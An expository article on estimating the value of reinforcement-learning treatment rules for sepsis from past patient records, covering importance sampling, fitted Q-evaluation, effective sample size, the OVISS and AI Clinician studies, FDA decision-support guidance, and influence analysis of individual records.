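# Showing clinicians the patient records behind an AI model's estimate of treatment value

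## Estimating what a treatment rule is worth from past patient records

A decision-support system is software that advises clinicians on diagnosis or treatment but leaves the decision to them. Some of these systems recommend a patient's next treatment, such as how much fluid to give or whether to start a drug that raises blood pressure. Developers often derive these recommendations from past patients' records using reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions whose results arrive late. They may then use the same kind of records to claim that patients would do better under the software's advice than under current practice, before any clinician has followed the recommendations.

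Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one treatment rule from the records of patients treated under another. It produces a single number, and a clinician can't tell from that number which patients' records it depends on. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) proposed influence analysis as a partial remedy in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*. The method identifies the records whose removal would change the estimate most, so that clinicians can inspect them. What a clinician can learn from one of these records depends on how the calculation used it.

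Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) make a claim of this kind in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. Their system is for sepsis, a condition in which an infection leads to organ failure. A language model proposes doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs, and a second model picks among the proposals. Using the records of 500 patients kept out of training, they estimated that the system would outperform clinicians by 0.214 on a scale where death counts as −1 and survival as +1, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. They did not treat any patients with the system, and they say a prospective study is the necessary next step.

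Most of the field uses past patient records to evaluate its models. *Insulin4RL* (2026), which introduces a dataset on insulin dosing, describes off-policy evaluation as the de facto standard for judging whether such models are safe and effective. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies published since 2016 and found that 45 relied on historical records alone and only three had run a prospective trial in people.

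### What the records contain

A patient in intensive care has a mean arterial pressure that has dropped to 58 millimetres of mercury, low enough to threaten the organs. A clinician gives half a litre of fluid through a vein, and at the next decision the pressure is 66. In reinforcement learning, the state is the summary of the patient at the moment of decision, the treatment is what the clinician did, and the reward is a score for what followed. The state, treatment, reward and next state form a transition, which is one step of care. A trajectory is the whole sequence of transitions for one patient.

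Gottesman and colleagues (2020) studied patients like this one from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital stays. They described each patient's state with 29 variables, including blood pressure, urine output, level of consciousness and earlier treatments. They divided doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) into four levels each, giving 16 possible treatments. The reward ranged from −1 to 0 and depended on the next blood pressure. The evaluation used 346 trajectories containing 6,863 transitions.

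The researchers had to infer some of the decisions, because a clinician who sees a low reading and chooses to wait usually leaves no entry. They inferred a decision wherever the pressure fell below 60 and no other decision point lay within an hour, then added points so that no gap exceeded four hours. Studies of sepsis have mostly used a simpler method, aggregating all the data into 4-hour steps. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) tested this convention against shorter steps.

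The return is the sum of a trajectory's rewards, with later rewards counting slightly less:

$$g=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, often 0.99. The reward defines what counts as a better rule. Pei and colleagues score only death or survival at the end of the stay. A septic-shock study called OVISS, which *ABC'S of AI* uses as a worked example for clinicians, subtracted 20 for a death and added 1 whenever the dose of norepinephrine, a vasopressor, came down. Over a long stay, these small rewards can add up to more than the penalty for death. A rule with a high value under a blood-pressure reward keeps blood pressure up, but it may not keep more patients alive.

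A treatment rule, or policy, says which treatment to give in each state, either by naming one treatment or by assigning probabilities to several. The evaluation policy is the rule being assessed. The behaviour policy is the rule that clinicians in the records actually followed, and it nearly always involves probabilities, because two clinicians may respond differently to the same measurements. The value of a policy is the average return that patients would have under it. If hospitals could adopt the evaluation policy for a while, they could estimate its value by averaging the returns. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate that average from the records of patients treated under the behaviour policy, and there are two main ways to do this.

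### Importance sampling: counting some patients more than others

Some past patients happened to receive what the evaluation policy would have given them. Importance sampling gives these patients more weight and the others less, until the records resemble a sample made under the evaluation policy. A patient's weight is a product with one factor for each decision:

$$w=\prod_{t=0}^{T}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

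The numerator is the probability that the evaluation policy would choose treatment $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the denominator is the probability that clinicians would. The ratio does not depend on how the patient's body responds, because the probability of each response to a given treatment in a given state is the same under both rules and cancels.

Suppose a clinician made two treatment decisions for patient E, who had low blood pressure. The clinician first gave fluid, which the evaluation policy would do with probability 0.9 in that state and clinicians do with probability 0.3. The clinician then started a vasopressor, for which the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4. Dividing the policy's probability by the clinicians' gives ratios of 3 and 2, and multiplying these gives patient E a weight of 6. The weight is high because this course of treatment is uncommon now but would be common under the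 evaluation policy, so patient E's record represents many patients who never had it.

The plain estimate multiplies each return by its weight and averages over all $N$ patients. The weighted estimate divides by the total weight instead:

$$\hat v_{\text{plain}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_n g_n \qquad\qquad \hat v_{\text{weighted}}=\frac{\sum_{n} w_n g_n}{\sum_{n} w_n}$$

Suppose that the records hold five patients and that the return is 1 for survival and 0 for death.

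| Patient | Weight | Return | Weight × return | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| E | 6 | 1 | 6 | 60% |
| Total | 10 | 2 | 6.5 | 100% |

Two of the five survived, so the value of current practice is 0.40. The plain estimate for the evaluation policy is 6.5 / 5 = 1.3, an impossible survival rate of 130%. Over many samples, the weights average one and the plain estimate is right on average, but in a small sample a few large weights can push it far outside the possible range. The weighted estimate is 6.5 / 10 = 0.65, which developers could report as a rise in survival from 40% to 65%.

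The weighted version always stays within the range of the returns, which is much of the reason people prefer it. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) lists it among the standard measures for intensive-care data. It introduces some bias but often has a smaller variance, as *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) notes. The bias is easiest to see when the records contain only one patient. The weight then cancels, so the estimate is that patient's return, which on average measures current practice rather than the new rule. Adding patients reduces the bias, unless one or two of them have most of the weight.

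### Estimating what clinicians would have done

The denominators were given in the example, but in real records they are unknown, because charts don't record that a clinician had a 30% chance of giving fluid. Researchers estimate them with a model that predicts the treatment from the state. The model needs to be well calibrated, meaning that among the states where it predicts a treatment with probability 0.3, clinicians gave that treatment about 30% of the time. A model can pick the most likely treatment correctly and still be poorly calibrated.

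Small errors in the estimated probability matter because the weight is divided by it. If the estimated chance of clinicians giving patient E fluid were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the weight would be 9 and the weighted estimate 0.73. At 0.4, the weight would be 4.5 and the estimate 0.59. Errors also multiply along a trajectory. The median trajectory in the low-blood-pressure data has 18 steps, so if the ratio at each step were 10% too high, the patient's weight would be more than five times too high.

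Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, found that in a simulated navigation task where they knew the true action probabilities, an average error of only 0.06 in estimating them could shift the value estimate by more than 50%. They then compared several models of clinicians' behaviour on sepsis records. They scored each model by its distance from the treatments that clinicians gave to physiologically similar patients in held-out data, where 0 is a perfect match. A neural network scored 0.213 for the least ill patients and 0.426 for the most severely ill, who are few. A nearest-neighbour model, which estimates the probabilities from similar past cases, scored 0.129 and 0.199 for the same groups.

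That comparison somewhat favours the nearest-neighbour model, since the target was an average over neighbours. Raghu and colleagues also ran a test without this flaw. They split the patients in two, treated the clinicians' behaviour in one half as the evaluation policy, and estimated its value from the other half, so they could check the estimate against actual outcomes. With a random split, the mean squared error was 2.48 for the nearest-neighbour model and 4.04 for the neural network. When they made the two halves differ in their use of vasopressors, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65.

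### Effective sample size

In the five-patient table one patient carries 60% of the weight. Had E died, the estimate would have been 0.05. The effective sample size expresses this dependence as a number of patients. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

For the table, the formula gives 100 / 41.5, or about 2.4, so these five weighted patients give roughly the precision of 2.4 patients with equal weights. The formula returns the full count if all the weights are equal, and a number close to 1 if one patient has nearly all the weight. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019), which takes the formula from a textbook by Art Owen, recommends it as a routine check because a small value makes it hard to know how good the new policy is. The formula uses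 only the weights, so anyone can apply it before looking at the outcomes.

Recent medical studies report very low effective sample sizes. Pei and colleagues report 1.9 for their 500 test patients. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluates treatment rules for preventing further strokes and reports an effective sample size of 0.21% of 44,894 patients, or fewer than 100 people. It sets 10% as the minimum for trusting importance sampling. Rhee attributes the low figure to uneven prescribing, as the most common of the six treatments was about 35 times as frequent as the rarest. In sepsis, much of the problem seems to come from the length of the trajectories. Pei and colleagues also evaluated a simple model that only imitates clinicians, and even its effective sample size was 2.46, because slight departures from the estimated behaviour policy compound from step to step.

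A policy that names only one treatment in each state makes this worse. The numerator of each ratio is then 1 or 0, and a single disagreement during the stay removes the patient from the calculation. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found that on average only 25 of 3,855 test patients kept a weight above zero under a learned sepsis policy. They also call this count the effective sample size, although the formula above defines it differently and can never give a larger number. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 time steps compared with 13 for the whole group.

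### Fitted Q-evaluation: learning the worth of each step

Importance sampling needs whole courses of treatment that agree with the evaluation policy. Fitted Q-evaluation needs only single steps, which it links together by regression. It learns a function $\hat q(s,a)$, the expected return from giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and following the evaluation policy from then on. In round $i$, each transition in the records supplies one training example, with the state and treatment as input and this target:

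$$y_i=r+\gamma\,\hat q_{i-1}\big(s',\pi_e(s')\big)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\pi_e(s')$ is the treatment the evaluation policy would choose there. If the policy spreads probability over several treatments, the last term becomes an average over them.

Suppose the patient with a pressure of 58 had a reward of −0.3 after the fluid. The function starts at zero, so the first round's target is just the reward, and the regression estimates the average immediate reward for each kind of state and treatment. At the next decision, with the pressure at 66, the clinician gave nothing, but the evaluation policy would have started a low dose of vasopressor. The second round's target therefore uses the first round's estimate for a low dose of vasopressor in similar states, regardless of what the clinician did. If that estimate is −0.1, the new target is −0.3 + 0.99 × (−0.1), or about −0.40. The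 regression is then fitted again to the new targets. Each round adds one more step of future rewards, so after as many rounds as the longest trajectory has steps, the function covers whole stays. The value estimate is the average of $\hat q$ over patients' first states, each paired with the treatment that the evaluation policy would choose there.

Any regression method will work. In their 2020 paper, Gottesman and colleagues mostly use a transparent one, which averages over past transitions with the same treatment and a state within a fixed distance. Pei and colleagues train three neural networks for each policy and average their predictions.

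Because the method substitutes the evaluation policy's treatment at each next step, it can learn from patients whose clinicians departed from the policy halfway through. This substitution is also its weak point, because the figure used in the second round is an extrapolation unless clinicians gave a low dose of vasopressor to patients in roughly that state. With importance sampling, the effective sample size collapses in such a case, which alerts the analyst to the problem. A neural network gives no such warning, since it produces a plausible figure for any pairing of state and treatment. Rhee rules out importance sampling and chooses fitted Q-evaluation as the least problematic method for the stroke data.

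Pei and colleagues combine the two approaches in a doubly robust estimator, which starts with fitted Q-evaluation and uses importance weights to correct for its prediction errors. They report a gain of 0.214 and note that fitted Q-evaluation alone also estimates a gain. However, both estimates use the same fitted predictions, and the correction depends on weights with an effective sample size of about two. The interval from 0.091 to 0.300 holds the fitted models fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from training them. Pei and colleagues decline to interpret the result as an effect on mortality.

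### Three assumptions

All of these estimates assume overlap, meaning that the records contain the treatments the evaluation policy would choose, in the states where it would choose them. Formally, wherever $\pi_b(a\mid s)$ is zero, $\pi_e(a\mid s)$ must be zero too. If clinicians never withhold vasopressors from patients with a pressure of 45, reweighting the records cannot show what withholding them would do. Rare treatments cause nearly as much trouble as absent ones, because the estimate then depends on a handful of patients. In 2018 Gottesman and colleagues concluded that researchers should confine themselves to policies close to what clinicians already do. Such policies can improve practice only modestly, but the records can be used to evaluate them.

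The estimates also assume no hidden confounding, meaning that no unrecorded fact affected both the treatment and the outcome. For example, a clinician might start a vasopressor after noticing cold, mottled skin that nobody enters in the record. Patients with that sign are sicker and die more often, but in the data they look the same as patients with equal blood pressure who did not get the drug, so the drug appears to cause the extra deaths. Neither method can correct for this, since both compare patients only on what the state contains. No statistical test can show that the records include every such fact, so people who know how clinicians make the decision have to judge whether they do. Researchers may also drop a recorded fact from the state when they condense a long history into a few variables.

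Severity can distort an estimate even when it is recorded. In Rhee's standard analysis of the stroke registry, a learned policy had an estimated advantage over physicians of 0.0069 on the study's reward scale, which was just statistically significant. The advantage rose to 0.0101 when Rhee changed the reward to penalize neurological worsening in the first three days. Both rewards depended mainly on disability at three months, which reflects how ill the patient was on arrival as well as how well the treatment worked. Rhee then subtracted from both the disability score and the penalty what each patient's baseline condition predicted, and the advantage fell to 0.0025, which chance could explain. In principle, the subtraction should not change the gap between two policies, because both start from the same patients. The drop therefore suggests that the fitted estimate had counted some of the difference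 in severity as a benefit of treatment. This evidence is not conclusive, because the policy itself depends on the reward used in training, and Rhee allows that the adjustment may remove up to about a quarter of any true benefit.

Finally, the records must be in true time order. The state has to describe the patient before the treatment, and the reward has to describe what came after it. If a nurse enters a bolus of fluid an hour late, the patient's blood pressure seems to recover before the fluid is given, and the calculation attributes the recovery to doing nothing. Preparing the data can introduce the same error even when the original entries are correct. When Frost and colleagues sorted intensive-care records into fixed intervals, they reversed the order of more than 70% of the glucose readings and insulin adjustments that fell within the same interval.

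## Why clinicians have to judge claims of treatment value

Prospective trials of treatment rules are rare, so clinicians usually learn about a rule from a journal article that estimates its value, and they have to decide from the article how much to believe the estimate. The septic-shock study OVISS is a prominent recent example.

### The OVISS claim

In septic shock, blood pressure falls so low that the patient needs a vasopressor, usually norepinephrine at first. International guidelines suggest adding a second drug, vasopressin, if the pressure stays too low, but no randomized trial has established when to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a rule for this decision on the records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. Each hour, for up to 120 hours after the onset of shock, the rule recommends either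 starting vasopressin or waiting. They evaluated it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

The rule recommends starting vasopressin far more often than clinicians do, and in patients who are less ill. The table gives the figures for the 10,217 outside patients. All rows except the first are medians when the drug is started.

| | Clinicians | Rule |
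|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ failure score (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |
| Blood lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Kalimouttou and colleagues support the rule with two main results. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated that it would earn 31 more points of reward than clinicians' practice (95% interval 15 to 52). They also compared hours when the clinician's choice matched the rule with hours when it did not, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. Matching the rule was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91) and about half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy, but not with any difference in mechanical ventilation.

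The 31 points are hard to translate into lives saved. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a May 2025 appraisal for intensive-care clinicians, sets out the scoring. Besides the 20-point penalty for death, patients gain 1 point for each hour they survive and between 1 and 3 points for improvements in blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. Without the points for improvements, a patient who dies after 44 hours scores 24, the same as one who is well enough to move to an ordinary ward after 24 hours. At most 43% of the patients in any of the outside datasets died, so preventing every death would remove fewer than 9 penalty points per patient. If the 31 points are on this scale, most must come from the hourly rewards. Kalimouttou and colleagues also report a separate difference for each of five parts of the reward, but these range from 25 to 35, so they can't simply add up to 31,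 and the scale remains unclear.

### What readers could check

The study gave readers plenty of information to judge it by, and *ABC'S of AI* commends the breadth of its sensitivity tests. Several of the tests address hidden confounding. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both the treatment and the deaths to explain the result away. The E-value was 1.46, so a factor that raised the odds of each by about half would be enough. The records did not include the source of the infection or when clinicians brought it under control, and either could plausibly have associations that strong.

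The researchers also ran two checks in which their analysis should find no effect. The first tested whether following the rule predicted deaths in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered time blocks, and gave an odds ratio of 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44). The second tested a dummy rule that starts vasopressin in everyone two hours after onset, and gave an odds ratio of 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). Neither result is statistically significant, which is mildly reassuring, but both intervals are wide enough to include a false effect as large as the claimed one, in the opposite direction.

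Other checks weakened the result. When the researchers added features of the hospital and the intensive care unit, the odds ratio in the largest dataset was 0.87 (interval 0.75 to 1.01). Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 changed the main odds ratio to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). The results also lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted every part of the reward equally. In the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the difference in reward was 15 points (−48 to 129).

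Kalimouttou and colleagues explained the rule with Shapley additive explanations (SHAP), a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. The most important inputs were the time since the onset of shock, the organ failure score, the norepinephrine dose and the lactate level. A clinician can use this list to check whether the rule relies on sensible inputs. The list doesn't show whether patients do better under the rule, because a rule can use the right measurements and still recommend the wrong treatment.

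The main article does not report an effective sample size, but its counts allow a rough calculation. The rule never recommended vasopressin for 1,333 of the outside patients. Clinicians gave it to 824 of them, so neither the rule nor the clinicians chose it for the other 509. Among the 2,362 patients for whom both chose vasopressin, they chose the same hour for 338. Care therefore agreed with the rule throughout for about 847 of 10,217 patients, or 8%, assuming that all the counts refer to the same group. If the rule names one treatment with certainty, only these patients have any weight in the estimate, and only 338 of them received vasopressin. The effective sample size would be smaller than 847 if some of these patients had much larger weights than others.

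The article does show individual patients in one figure, which plots the hour-by-hour treatment of 100 randomly selected patients in each of two panels, with a black box where a patient died. A random sample represents the whole group fairly, but it is a poor way to find the patients who most influence the estimate. A reader can't tell which of the plotted patients had large weights and which had none.

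### How critics responded

The Bottom Line concentrates on the difference between the rule's choices and clinicians' choices. The training method let the rule choose, without penalty, treatments that clinicians had never given to patients in a similar state. The evaluation then gave little weight to patients whose clinicians disagreed with the rule. These were probably the difficult cases, where a clinician would most want to know whether the rule is right. The appraisal also notes that the researchers did not report how many extreme weights they truncated in the mortality analysis, or how accurate their model of clinicians' behaviour was. It still favours testing such a system on real patients, with a human checking each decision.

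*ABC'S of AI* questions whether the benefit OVISS reports is plausible. Randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs show a smaller benefit, with a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). Part of this gap arises because OVISS reports an odds ratio, which is further from 1 than the corresponding relative risk when deaths are common. The article also criticizes the simple rules that OVISS used for comparison. One rule waited for a norepinephrine dose above 0.7, although some clinicians add vasopressin at 0.25 to 0.5. Outperforming a rule that starts treatment so late is weak evidence that a complicated model is necessary.

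Clinicians also disagree about what OVISS implies for treatment. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive-care physician Natalie Achamallah says OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians, but she takes it as evidence that starting vasopressin earlier improves outcomes, in line with current guidelines. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, points to the higher mortality of patients who start the drug at high norepinephrine doses or lactate levels, and concludes that survival depends mainly on how ill patients are when they start vasopressin and less on the exact timing. If so, early treatment could look beneficial partly because it goes to patients who are less sick. Adjusting for the recorded measurements removes some of this difference,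 but nobody can tell from the summary figures how much remains.

### The AI Clinician and later sepsis policies

The debate is older than OVISS. In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. It sorts patients into clusters with similar measurements, treats each cluster as a state, and chooses among 25 combinations of doses. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that its choices were better on average than clinicians' choices. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) gave further details for readers from intensive care and machine learning, two fields with little contact. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI treatment recommendations, cites an estimate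 that systems like the AI Clinician could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

Other researchers soon found reasons for doubt. The 2018 analysis by Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, in which only 25 of 3,855 patients kept any weight, examined a learned sepsis policy of this general type. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) cite earlier work arguing that every off-policy evaluation method is unreliable for sepsis, and that the best may fail to separate obviously good policies from obviously bad ones. They put the estimates for their own sepsis policy in a supplement and did not claim that the policy would outperform clinicians.

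A more recent test shows how badly the estimates can disagree. As a comparison for their language-model system, Pei and colleagues built a policy on the AI Clinician's approach, using a neural network instead of clusters. The policy looked better than current practice by fitted Q-evaluation (0.646 against 0.567 for clinicians) but far worse by the doubly robust method (−0.517 against 0.667). The effective sample size was 1.0, because one of the 500 test patients had nearly all the weight.

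They also evaluated two policies whose results are easy to check against common sense. A policy that picks treatments at random scored −1.498 by the doubly robust method, below the lowest possible value of −1. A model that only imitates clinicians should score about as well as clinicians do, but its doubly robust estimate was −0.481, with an interval from −0.819 to 0.896. That interval includes the clinicians' score, but it also covers most of the possible range.

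The estimated gain of 0.214 for the language-model system has the same weakness. Pei and colleagues had capped the ratio at each step, but one patient still accounted for two-thirds of the total weight by the end of the stay. The cap affected 47% of the steps, but removing it barely changed the system's value. Pei and colleagues note that another group reported an effective sample size of 3.33 from 2,531 intensive-care admissions, so the problem is not unique to their system.

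They then tried the language model at a hospital in Beijing, where they blended each policy with clinicians' estimated behaviour until no patient had too much weight. The estimated gain fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Because this interval includes zero, the more dependable of the two evaluations did not establish a benefit. The blending may not be the reason for the smaller gain, since this evaluation also involved different patients and only five possible treatments.

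Pei and colleagues give clinicians a written rationale with each recommendation. After the system chooses a treatment, a separate model writes the rationale from the patient's recent measurements, without using anything from the calculation of value. In their illustration, the system recommends continuing large volumes of fluid for a patient with stable blood pressure and normal lactate, and an imagined reviewer reduces the dose. A display like this could help a clinician catch a poor recommendation, but not judge the figure of 0.214, because the rationale contains nothing about the patients whose data produced it.

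### How a harmful rule can score well

Nanayakkara and colleagues describe a failure that can occur without the warning of a low effective sample size. For example, a rule might give no treatment to critically ill patients. Clinicians almost never do this, so these patients' records rarely match the rule and get weights near zero. Most of the deaths are in these records, so those deaths drop out of the calculation.

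Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients. Eighty are moderately ill, and 76 of them survive. Twenty are critically ill, all of them receive treatment, and 8 survive. Actual survival is 84%. Now suppose a rule treats the moderately ill exactly as clinicians do and withholds treatment from the critically ill. The 80 moderately ill patients each have a weight of 1, and the other 20 have a weight of 0. The weighted estimate is

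$$\hat v=\frac{76}{80}=0.95$$

The harmful rule appears to raise survival from 84% to 95%. The records contain no critically ill patient who went untreated, so they lack the overlap needed to evaluate the rule. The effective sample size of 80 still seems adequate because the formula measures only how evenly the weights are spread among patients with nonzero weights.

Real records may include a few such patients. Nanayakkara and colleagues mention one common reason: a family decides, after talking with the physician, to stop extraordinary measures. Suppose one of the 20 critically ill patients went untreated for this reason and died. The estimated probability that clinicians withhold treatment in that state is then 1 in 20, so this patient has a weight of 20, and the estimate becomes 76 / (80 + 20), or 76%. This one patient lowers the estimate by 19 percentage points and turns an apparent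 benefit into an apparent harm. The new estimate is less misleading, even though it looks less precise because the effective sample size has dropped from 80 to about 21.

Nanayakkara and colleagues found that their policy consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, while clinicians gave them only about 40% of the time, and less in the last ten hours. They caution against concluding that the clinicians were making mistakes, because families often decided to stop treatment, and the data did not include those decisions. An intensive-care clinician would quickly think of this explanation, but a model trained on these records cannot infer it.

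### What the FDA means by independent review

In the United States, whether clinicians can check a recommendation also affects how the government regulates the software. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must offer recommendations to health professionals, and must allow them to "independently review the basis" of those recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets these conditions in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (current version 29 January 2026). Software that fails a condition may still reach hospitals, but the agency treats it as a device.

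The agency uses "independent review" to mean that professionals understand the basis of a recommendation well enough to rely mainly on their own judgement when treating an individual patient. It recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and validated the software. They should describe the data in enough detail for professionals to assess whether the patients resemble their own, including disease conditions, collection sites, sex and ethnicity. They should also state whether they kept development and validation data separate, and report the results of validation studies, including groups in which performance was untested or highly variable. The software should flag missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs for the patient being treated. The agency wants the most relevant information to come first so that professionals aren't overloaded.

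The examples in the guidance show how much detail this involves. A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, fails the review condition because its developer has not adequately disclosed the inputs, how the cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs passes when it supplies the full reports of the clinical studies behind the ranking and identifies the studies that best match the patient. None of the examples requires a developer to show individual past patients, or the records on which an estimate of benefit most depends. A developer could therefore follow all of these recommendations without telling a clinician that one patient held two-thirds of the weight in an estimate.

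The FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive task to meet the review condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for its recommendations. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. Its list of devices includes software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm. A rule like the one in OVISS would very probably be a device too, because it makes hourly decisions for patients in shock and the agency elsewhere counts hourly readings of heart rate and blood oxygen as a signal pattern.

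This reasoning applies to a clinician at the bedside, but a value estimate concerns the rule as a whole, so a hospital can examine it before adopting the software. A group of clinicians could spend an afternoon reading the records behind such an estimate, even if the rule will later make recommendations every hour.

### The argument for showing records

The case for giving clinicians these records depends on four premises, and each is open to a serious objection.

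The sepsis evaluations are good evidence that an estimate may rest on a small number of records. Inspecting those records is then practical, since a clinician can read five records but not five thousand. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* also warns that the number of patients who effectively count, called the effective sample size, depends on the policy under evaluation, so a large database doesn't guarantee a large effective sample. The main objection is that a low effective sample size doesn't prove that an estimate is fragile. Dutta, Liu and Tang, in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation*, argue that researchers read too much into the usual formula for it, which is an approximation motivated by one kind of weighted estimator. Fitted Q-evaluation has no trajectory weights, so analysts who use it have to measure directly how far the estimate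 moves when they remove a record.

Some of the records that most affect the estimate may be wrong or atypical. Importance sampling makes this more likely than in a random selection, because it gives a patient a large weight when clinicians rarely chose the treatment in that state. Clinicians usually have a reason for an unusual treatment, and the reason may be missing from the data. A typing error in a dose can also look like an unusual treatment. But discarding atypical patients can remove evidence needed for the estimate. If a new rule would make a rare treatment common, the few patients who received it are the only direct evidence about it.

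A clinician can often identify misleading records that statistical tests cannot. A test can show that a patient's treatment was improbable, but it can't distinguish a charting error from a family's decision or a sound response to something the physician saw. A clinician who reads the course of the illness may recognize which it was. But clinicians mostly work from the same incomplete chart the model uses and may also know how the patient fared, so they may find a reason to reject any case that contradicts their own practice. Cause and effect are also hard to see in one patient. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* describes the influence of sepsis treatments on individual outcomes as largely unknowable. These problems matter less if the clinician only has to judge whether the recorded course is believable, not whether the treatment worked. In their low-blood-pressure study, Gottesman, Futoma and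 colleagues asked a clinician this kind of question.

The clinician's verdict has to improve the judgement of the estimate. It can do so when a record contains a data error, since analysts can correct the entry and run the calculation again. In the example of the untreated patient, a clinician would rightly say that the patient died after the family stopped treatment and does not represent critically ill patients in general. But if the analysts then delete the record, the estimate goes back to 95% and the harmful rule looks excellent again. They should instead conclude that these records cannot be used to evaluate the rule. A verdict on a record is therefore useful only if the analysts also ask what evidence remains without that record. Even then, reading a few influential records will not reveal an error that affects thousands of patients slightly, and a review that finds no problems could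 make people overconfident.

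## How far one record moves the estimate

Influence analysis begins by measuring how much the estimate depends on each record. Gottesman and colleagues define the total influence of record $j$ as the estimate without the record minus the estimate with it:

$$I_j=\hat v_{-j}-\hat v$$

A negative influence means that the estimate falls without the record, so the record had been raising it.

What counts as a record depends on the estimator. The analyst removes a patient's whole trajectory for importance sampling, but only one transition from a patient's stay for fitted Q-evaluation.

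Fitted Q-evaluation also has an individual influence, which is the change in the value at transition $i$ when the analyst removes transition $j$:

$$I_{i,j}=\hat q_{-j}(s_i,a_i)-\hat q(s_i,a_i)$$

The total influence is the average of these changes over the starting points. Gottesman and colleagues count a patient's first transition as a starting point only if the clinician gave the treatment that the evaluation policy would have chosen. The regression still uses transitions from the other patients.

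They judge whether an influence is large by dividing its size by the size of the estimate, $|I_j|/|\hat v|$, and flag records for which this ratio exceeds a threshold, which was 5% in their experiments.

### Influence in importance sampling

For importance sampling, nobody has to repeat the calculation, because a short formula gives the answer. Let $W$ be the total weight of all patients. The weighted sum of returns is then $W\hat v$. Removing patient $j$ subtracts $w_jg_j$ from that sum and $w_j$ from the total weight:

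$$\hat v_{-j}=\frac{W\hat v-w_jg_j}{W-w_j}$$

Subtracting $\hat v$ from both sides and simplifying gives the influence:

$$I_j=\frac{w_j}{W-w_j}\,\big(\hat v-g_j\big)$$

The first factor is the patient's weight relative to everyone else's, and the second is the gap between the estimate and the patient's return. A patient needs both a relatively large weight and a gap to be influential, so someone with a large weight has no influence if their return equals the estimate.

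In the earlier example of five patients, the total weight was 10 and the weighted estimate was 0.65. Patient E survived and had a weight of 6, so E's influence is 6/4 × (0.65 − 1) = −0.525, and the estimate without E is 0.125. Patient D died and had a weight of 2, so D's influence is 2/8 × (0.65 − 0) = 0.1625, and the estimate without D is 0.8125. Removing patient B, who survived but had a weight of only 0.5, hardly changes the estimate.

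| Patient removed | Weight | Return | Weighted estimate without the patient | Influence | Share of the estimate | Influence on the plain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.684 | +0.034 | 5% | +0.325 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.632 | −0.018 | 3% | +0.200 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.722 | +0.072 | 11% | +0.325 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0.8125 | +0.1625 | 25% | +0.325 |
| E | 6 | 1 | 0.125 | −0.525 | 81% | −1.175 |

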